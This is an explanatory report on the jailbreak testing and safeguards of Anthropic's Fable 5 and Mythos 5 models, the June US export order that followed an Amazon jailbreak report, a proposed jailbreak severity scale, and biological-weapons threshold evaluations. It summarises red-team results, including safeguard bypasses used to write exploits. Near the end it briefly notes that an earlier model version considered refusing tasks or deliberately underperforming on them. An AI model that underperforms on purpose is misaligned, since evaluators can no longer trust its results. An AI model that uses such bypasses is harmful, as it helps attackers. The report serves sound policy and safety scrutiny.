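Anthropic says that most of these tasks were simple, and that some only involved encrypting files on a remote server. An attacker who wanted to do just that would have little reason to try to get past Fable 5's safeguards, since the older models are far easier to misuse. But the 5% came from one automated attacker, and a skilled person with several days might do better.

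Anthropic published UK AISI's interim findings in the system card. Within a few hours, the institute's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, they had extended it to agent tasks, where it sometimes got the model to take several harmful steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, but they were still changing the attack when Fable 5 came out.

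UK AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing window was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks, which were new to it. The findings still show that skilled testers can make real progress in less time than Anthropic expected the filter to hold.

They also help explain why the unnamed partner got no harmful answers to single questions about planning attacks, developing exploits or avoiding detection. That partner tried 30 jailbreaks that were already public, while UK AISI developed its own and got such answers in hours. The filter therefore seems good at stopping people who copy known methods, but much less certain to stop experts who can develop new ones.

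Trajectory Labs had the most complete success, using Opus 4.8 behind Fable 5's safeguards to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. It had developed the attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. Its jailbreaks for simpler tasks did not work on other tasks. It then spent roughly five days looking for a universal jailbreak and did not find one, although it got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agent tasks.

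Anthropic said at launch that it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks "on our production system" for more complex and realistic tasks. Exploiting Firefox is a realistic task, so the statement is presumably true only because Trajectory Labs attacked Opus 4.8. Someone who read only the launch post could easily conclude that nobody had beaten these safeguards on a serious task.

### How much the 1,000 hours show

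In the system card, Anthropic says it believes the roughly 100,000 attempts in the public bounty correspond to "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort". The hours seem to have been estimated rather than timed. They average 36 seconds per attempt, so most attempts were presumably short and ended in a block. A thousand hours divided among many people making quick attempts is also weaker evidence than the same time from a few experts who build on what they learn.

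The public bounty used the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe. A probe reads a model's internal activations, so each model needs its own. Anthropic trained the bounty's probe using Opus 4.8, on the same data as Fable 5's. The two systems are probably about equally hard to beat, but a weakness in one probe might not exist in the other.

The private bounty did use Fable 5, but its 2,000 submissions, none of them successful, were too few to rule out a considerably weaker filter. The public target was jailbroken twice in 100,000 attempts. At that rate, 2,000 submissions would produce an average of 0.04 successes, so none would be expected. If Fable 5 were 20 times easier to jailbreak, the average would be 0.8, and there would still be about a 45% chance of seeing no success. These estimates are rough because they treat all attempts as equal and independent, which they surely were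 not, and the private participants may have been more skilled.

Bounty participants also had fewer options than an ordinary developer. They had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic acknowledges both limits and adds that the private program was brief and that its identity checks reduced the number of attempts. However, bounty participants did not have to worry, as real attackers do, about Anthropic finding the attack later in stored traffic.

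Past experience is another reason for caution. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reported that government testers had found universal jailbreaks in the company's earlier safeguards, and that the company had used these findings to improve them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best-protected models were taking longer to jailbreak for some kinds of harmful request, but that vulnerabilities remained. A short test may therefore find no universal jailbreak only because the testers ran out of time.

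SecurityWeek drew a stronger conclusion than the launch post. It repeated the figure of 1,000 hours and wrote that outside red-teaming had also "failed to uncover critical bypasses", which it took as a sign of robustness. The launch post limited its claim about outside testers to long agent tasks and said that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

The tests support the claim that Fable 5 was much harder to misuse for hacking than Opus 4.8, and that known jailbreaks mostly failed against it. They also suggest that an expert team could probably unlock some individual tasks in about a week. They reveal little about how long the filter would hold against a well-funded group looking for a universal jailbreak, because nobody had published a test that long.

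### Jailbreak claims after the launch

The first public claim of a jailbreak came within days of the release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model through prompts alone, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes depend partly on what counts as a jailbreak. In July, for example, Anthropic said that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, is not a cybersecurity jailbreak. The company publishes those instructions itself. It also opened a program on the bug-reporting site HackerOne for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.

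Amazon researchers also found a way past the safeguards, and their report led to the export controls of 12 June. On 30 June, Anthropic described the jailbreaks reported so far as minor, meaning they unlocked requests within the safety margin or, at worst, ambiguous ones. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that expert researchers were still looking.

According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the June changes and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's opinion carries more weight than Anthropic's because it is independent of the company. But Anthropic's summary omits how long CAISI tested, what it tried and whether any attempt succeeded.

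### Fable 5.1 and the missing British test

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. "Critical" is the top level of a scale Anthropic proposed in July. The scale's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a lot of extra help. A universal jailbreak that experts took weeks to find and kept secret might therefore get a lower rating. The September statement leaves more room for serious jailbreaks than the June statement, which said there were no universal jailbreaks.

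Anthropic also reran its automated attacker and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Because Anthropic had removed two tasks, added seven and changed the grading, the new results are not directly comparable with the 5% from June.

This time, outside firms attacked the new model itself. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but did not produce a complete working exploit with Fable 5.1 alone or find a universal jailbreak. It reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted defensive work and that six others had produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers produced an exploit only with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps.

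Those four cases are hard to judge because Anthropic does not report a test of the weaker model working alone. Anthropic predicts that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, in which case the testers gained almost nothing from it. This would be worth testing because real attackers can use as many models as they like and divide the work among them however they choose.

The other firms found less. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got no working exploits in 24 scenarios, each based on a file with a known vulnerability. It also got useful information on two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

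Later in September, Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 were about as robust as Fable 5.1's. It again reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. By then the company was also relying on this type of safeguard for its cheaper models, so a method that broke one model's safeguards might also work on others.

Anthropic doesn't mention UK AISI, which had made some of the fastest progress against Fable 5, in its account of how it tested Fable 5.1's safeguards. Nor does it say there whether the institute's June attack eventually worked on long tasks. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute had no access before release to Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. In 2025, Anthropic described giving government testers early versions of its systems and safeguards. UK AISI can still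 find problems after a launch, but as eWeek points out, Anthropic can then no longer fix them before the public gets the model.

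## The export control order and the suspension of both models

On the evening of Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A report from Amazon about a way around Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the order. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed off for almost three weeks. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model.

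### What the order required

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Reuters and Bloomberg reporters saw copies. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

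Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. In it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that it needs a license to export something that other companies may export freely. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Just Security found the letter to Anthropic unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

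Lutnick justified the restrictions by citing a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, but he apparently gave no evidence of that risk. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, says the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

### Why the models went off for everyone

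US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French engineer working in Boston would still have needed a license. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and users had lost access to both models by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

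The government seems to have wanted this result. According to a reporter's account in Backlist, Amodei told Lutnick that the ban meant the model could not be available at all, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that an administration official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own systems.

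### What Amazon found

Amazon's researchers had used a prompting method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described the method as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws.

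Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same things, and reported on 30 June that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. The eight it named included Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest tier.

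These tests suggest that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new, but they are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked. Amazon's researchers may have used easy vulnerabilities because those were enough to show a gap in the safeguards. The same prompts might also have worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its account includes no results for harder targets.

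The exploit demonstration also showed that Fable 5's safeguards had missed something they were meant to stop, even if a much weaker model could have written the same code. Anthropic's own rules list writing exploits among the tasks that Fable 5 should block. The company's statement of 12 June mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and it did not mention the exploit code until its account of 30 June.

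### Two accounts of the hours before the order

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and, according to Herrera and Nolan, promptly told it about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies had called senior officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

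Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

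Both sides agree that Anthropic did not take the model down when asked. It left the model up because it thought the finding was minor. The factual dispute is mainly about how much time and information the company had. An hour and a half is very little time to assess a threat that nobody has described, but Anthropic could have suspended the model for a day while it found out more.

People close to Anthropic also said the government had known about the launch. One told Reuters that officials had tested and approved Fable 5. Axios's source said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government had not objected. This weaker claim seems safer, since the government's review scheme was voluntary and did not require approval.

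The Amazon report was probably not the only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after a dispute over which foreign organizations had access to Mythos. The news site Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

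Concern about foreign access, unlike the jailbreak, would explain why Lutnick's letter cited military intelligence and why it covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 users already had the model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so they didn't need a jailbreak.

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job.

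Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled it a supply-chain risk, which a court has since set aside, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Sacks denied any link between that dispute and the export order. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation. But this was a request, whereas the order to Anthropic threatened criminal penalties.

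### The legal grounds

The letter relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

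It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. When a customer in Paris uses the model, only text crosses the border, and the weights stay where they are. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside the export rules if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which implies that BIS did not already have it. That isn't conclusive, since legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already claims.

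The law also defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify such an item. It also did not explain why a rule about military intelligence in certain countries justified restrictions on people from Britain or Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on those grounds.

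Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". They report that the letter might also conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House also asked, in a letter of 18 June, whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler said in July that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters do not need one. His answer is incomplete because the order also relied on the section about emerging technologies, which has its own process.

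Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order vacated (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the suit after access was restored, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. The case ended without a ruling on whether Commerce can restrict access to a model in this way.

### Whether a narrow jailbreak justified a recall

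Anthropic argued that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It said that releases across the industry would essentially stop if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall. It also pointed to its other defenses, including monitoring and storing traffic for 30 days, which were meant to limit the damage from successful jailbreaks.

Sacks replied that a bypass letting someone operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

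Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, and found that other models could produce the same thing. The administration was concerned about the model behind the safeguards, which was much better at hacking than its public competitors. The administration's position is reasonable if the jailbreak was an early sign of a wider weakness. But the government published no evidence of one, and a temporary fix or a short pause would have addressed the same concern with less disruption.

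Applying the ban to allied countries drew some of the sharpest criticism. The blog thezvi quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who found it baffling that an administration willing to export advanced AI chips to China would bar Britain from using American models.

Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers, companies and hospitals were using or testing. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said the order was a wake-up call about depending on other countries' technology. Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the European Commission had already proposed measures that month to strengthen Europe's own AI and cloud industries. The order gave supporters of that effort a vivid example to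 cite.

Bracy reports that a senior White House official told Politico the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly, after spending hours trying to get Anthropic to cooperate. *The Once And Future Fable #2*, by thezvi, criticizes the government but warns readers not to assume that the company will be right next time. A developer that sells a model has a financial interest in judging a jailbreak to be minor, so someone else needs to be able to check that judgment.

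### How the controls ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a license. The letter also exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, which had more safeguards but remained restricted. This makes sense if the government cared most about who had access.

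Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented". Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but too little detail to help an attacker. The figure does not measure how well the classifier stops variations on that technique. The change also caused more false positives in routine coding and debugging.

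Anthropic reported that CAISI viewed both the old and new safeguards favorably. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Commerce issued the order. Even strong safeguards could have left more risk than officials would accept, but the government has not publicly explained how the order fits with CAISI's assessment.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

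- It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside the government's testers.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
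- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic set no dates or amounts for these, and left open how much earlier the access would be.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, added conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

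An executive order of 2 June set up an officially voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly avoided licensing. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not use the scheme, which gives the government considerable power over the process. One person familiar with the matter had already described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

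### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Much of the June dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had worked on with Project Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informative) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

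A jailbreak gets points on four axes, and the total determines its level. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the points are too low for the danger, for example because no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops, regardless of the other axes.

The table applies the draft to the Amazon finding, using the public descriptions of it. The judgments on the last three axes are rough.

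| Axis | What it measures | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0, because weaker public models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit code |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks the technique works on | Above 0, because it worked on several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Uncertain; the prompts were simple, but only one led to exploit code |
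| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | High, because defenders ask similar questions routinely |

The result is CJS-0. The technique was easy to find and worked more than once, but that doesn't count if it gave attackers nothing they didn't already have.

The rating therefore depends almost entirely on capability gain, which Anthropic measured itself. If the same prompts had also revealed one hard flaw that no weaker model could find, capability gain would have been above zero, the other three axes would have counted, and the finding could have been rated much higher. Both sides could have used the scale in June to see that they needed to test the technique on harder targets and compare the results with those of weaker models, though the scale would not have ended the argument.

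The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been severe. IT Brief New Zealand explains that it would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. Under the same rule, each stronger model on general sale lowers the score of some jailbreaks. This makes sense for measuring uplift, but the scores would not reveal that the whole industry's baseline had become dangerous.

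*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed similar criteria a few days earlier. Under the proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and judge its severity. The government would then choose a response to match that severity, from a simple patch to cutting off public access.

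Independent scoring would address a complaint from outside testers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which Gleave co-wrote, says that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release.

By September, Anthropic was using the scale's language in its statements about Fable 5.1. It is unclear whether any other developer has adopted the scale, so it cannot yet be called an industry standard.

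### Proposals for a legal power to block releases

Anthropic objected to the order, but on 12 June it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is set out in law and "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 30 June it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

Sacks had worked to keep licensing out of the June executive order because he thinks licensing would let the biggest labs shape the rules in their favor. The administration then used export law to impose a license requirement on one lab, with less notice and fewer chances to respond than a licensing statute would normally provide. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

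In a letter of 3 August, five senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, asked for a public legal framework (U.S. Senate, 2026). They accepted that the government might have had real security concerns, but argued that customers may choose Chinese models if they cannot predict whether American ones will stay available. They also asked the administration how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and whether companies would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence and a way to appeal.

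Kessler had told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". BIS could make its approach more predictable without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing category for newly controlled items to publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models need a license, although the doubts about remote access would remain.

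As of early December, Congress does not appear to have created a specific power to block releases. A developer that disagrees with the government about a jailbreak could therefore still receive a private letter like the one of 12 June, and would have to ask a court to decide whether the letter is lawful.

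## Why nearly all biology and chemistry questions were blocked

The export order was about hacking, but Fable 5's filters were broadest in biology and chemistry. At launch, programmers could use the model for most of their work, while Anthropic sent nearly every biology request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It did this even though it had concluded that Fable 5 fell just short of the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

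### The two thresholds

The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons, for which the main barrier is a shortage of experts. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

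Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as past CB-1, as it did several earlier models. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, the model scored 0.56, while experts averaged 0.221. On two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, it scored 0.91 and 0.77. Its answers on the second task were short and skipped steps that the graders rewarded. It did worse on a test of evading the checks that gene synthesis companies run on orders, with some success for two of ten pathogens. Anthropic's lowest level of concern starts at all ten.

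Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thinks the model could probably speed up an expert team working on a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. But to reach CB-2, a model must be able to replace experts, not just help them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this wording leaves out every other way a model could contribute. The objection seems right, since a state weapons program that already employs specialists would benefit from a model that speeds up their work.

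### The plant-disease exercise

The strongest piece of evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless task. Six biologists with PhDs were each paired with a specialist in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, and three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans.

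Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this result as a sign that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average.

With only six teams, however, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five even if both kinds of team were equally good. The result is therefore no evidence that generalists do better with the model, though it suggests that they were not far behind. Anthropic reports no teams that worked without Mythos 5, so it is unclear how large the specialists' lead would have been without it. The time saving is the graders' estimate, and nobody tested the plans on plants.

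### RNA design and viral shells

Two automated tests used unpublished data from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, so the model could not have memorized the answers. In the first, the model received RNA sequences with scores from a laboratory measurement, but was not told what the scores measured. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score as high as possible.

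Dyno had given the same task to 57 people since 2018, all among the strongest American candidates for jobs combining biology and machine learning. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it, and the model had two hours of computing time. Over eight attempts, Mythos 5's average beat at least 75% of the participants at design and 90% at prediction. One attempt produced a better design than any participant had. When Anthropic supplied eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview and allowed more time, Mythos 5's results improved on most measures. That matters because real research also involves learning from earlier results.

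The second test was about adeno-associated viruses, harmless viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy. Dyno supplied 1,000 modified versions of the virus's outer shell, and Mythos 5 had to estimate how likely each was to assemble correctly. Using only reasoning, it did better than a basic application of ESM-2, an AI system trained specifically on proteins.

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, uses this result to explain the new filter and credits the result to Mythos-class models. But according to the system card, every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onward beat ESM-2 on this test, presumably including Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 stood out more clearly when Anthropic added training data from a different type of the virus. The other models relied on the misleading data and became less accurate, while Mythos 5 stayed about as accurate. Anthropic saw this as a sign of better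 scientific judgment.

### What kept the model below CB-2

Two weaknesses counted most against CB-2. First, the model seldom proposed anything that reviewers considered novel. It combined published ideas well but tended to overcomplicate designs, and when it went beyond the literature, people needed their own expertise to tell its promising ideas from speculation. Second, it judged plans poorly. It often noticed a flaw in what it had been asked to do and went ahead anyway, and reviewers repeatedly had to make it revise or retract optimistic first drafts.

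The model also made up citations and data, made arithmetic errors and gave different estimates of the same quantity in separate sessions. In a trial with five three-person teams, participants rated its help as moderate to high on most steps of a harmful biological scenario, but every plan had critical gaps. In a similar chemistry trial, seven PhD chemists with the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet. The plans made with the model also ran into practical obstacles that it could not solve.

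Anthropic expects better software and prompting to fix some of these faults, including the invented citations, so the gap to CB-2 may narrow even without a new model. The human trials also used an earlier version without the usual safety training. That version considered refusing or deliberately doing badly on a small fraction of tasks, but Anthropic thinks this did not affect its conclusions. On the other hand, Anthropic gave less weight to impressive test scores because AI models often do worse in real work and getting the best out of them in science still takes a lot of expertise.

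The judgment rests mostly on whether reviewers found the model's ideas original and its plans sound. No score decides it, and no laboratory checked whether the model's biological designs would work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, which examines the same judgment for the successor Mythos 5.1, also notes that the judgment depends on tests that need many people. Such tests are slow to repeat, which is a problem when new models appear every few months.

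Anthropic's later assessments did not make the question much clearer. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic still rated the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, although it was more capable than Mythos 5.

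Anthropic added protections in June without waiting for a model to pass CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that many decisions now fall into this gray area, and proposes warning levels based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Outsiders could then see in advance what would trigger a broad filter, instead of learning about it when the model came out, as they did in June.

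### Drug design, hypotheses and genomics

Abilities that could help a weapons program are also useful in medicine. Anthropic said at launch that Mythos 5 had helped its protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster. In one study the model worked without human help, choosing where on a protein a drug should bind, running the design tools and recovering when they failed. It produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 targets.

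A strong candidate is still far from a medicine. Better evidence came in September, when Anthropic sent protein designs by Mythos 5.1 to two outside organizations for laboratory testing. Nearly half of the designs bound to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. The result came from Mythos 5's successor, but it makes the June claim more believable.

In genomics, Mythos 5 worked largely by itself for more than a week. It gathered data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and trained a small AI model to recognize cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. Anthropic says the small model outperformed a recent model published in *Science* that was 100 times larger. Anthropic had not published the work at launch, so outsiders could not check the comparison.

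The launch post also calls Mythos 5 Anthropic's first model to "consistently produce novel, compelling scientific hypotheses". In blind comparisons, company scientists preferred its molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. An outside laboratory working independently on the same problem supported one of Mythos 5's hypotheses, about a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that it is highly debated whether current language models can produce such hypotheses.

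This claim fits poorly with the system card, published the same day, which lists weak ideas as a main reason for keeping the model below CB-2. Both can be true, because being preferred to Opus models 80% of the time does not show how often the model's hypotheses were new. But accepting the launch claim in full is a reason to be less confident in the CB-2 decision.

Benchmark results in the system card give some idea of what scientists lost when Fable 5 handed their questions to Opus 4.8.

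| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench, problems that experts solved | Answer questions from raw biological data | 83.9% | 80.4% |
| BioMysteryBench, problems that experts did not solve | The same | 46.1% | 40.0% |
| Structural biology | Work out a molecule's function from its structure | 87.2% | 79.0% |
| Organic chemistry | Predict structures and reactions, plan syntheses | 90.1% | 86.2% |
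| Protocol troubleshooting | Find and fix errors in laboratory instructions | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| LABBench2, patent questions | Find and read evidence in patents | 79.8% | 68.8% |

The gaps range from 3.5 to 11 points, so the filter withheld fairly little from anyone with a short, well-defined question, whether a scientist or an attacker. It makes more sense as protection against long projects, in which a model has to learn from earlier attempts and avoid being misled by poor data.

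The BioMysteryBench scores may also be less reliable than they look. An anonymous biologist who examined the benchmark soon found apparent mistakes, described in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on the blog Cremieux. One question asks which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes in it are from mice. The biologist had not checked every question thoroughly and says some of the criticisms may be wrong.

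### From a narrow filter to a broad one

Anthropic had long used a filter for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it no longer trusted this filter to be enough because it was concerned that well-resourced groups would try to use its models for very dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

A narrow filter suits CB-1 better than CB-2. The known weapons are a limited list, so a developer can describe fairly precisely what to block. Work on a new weapon may consist of steps that each look like ordinary research, such as predicting whether a modified virus will hold together. A filter meant to stop such work has to cover much of modern biology, at least until it can tell projects apart more precisely. As with cybersecurity, Anthropic chose to block too much rather than delay the release.

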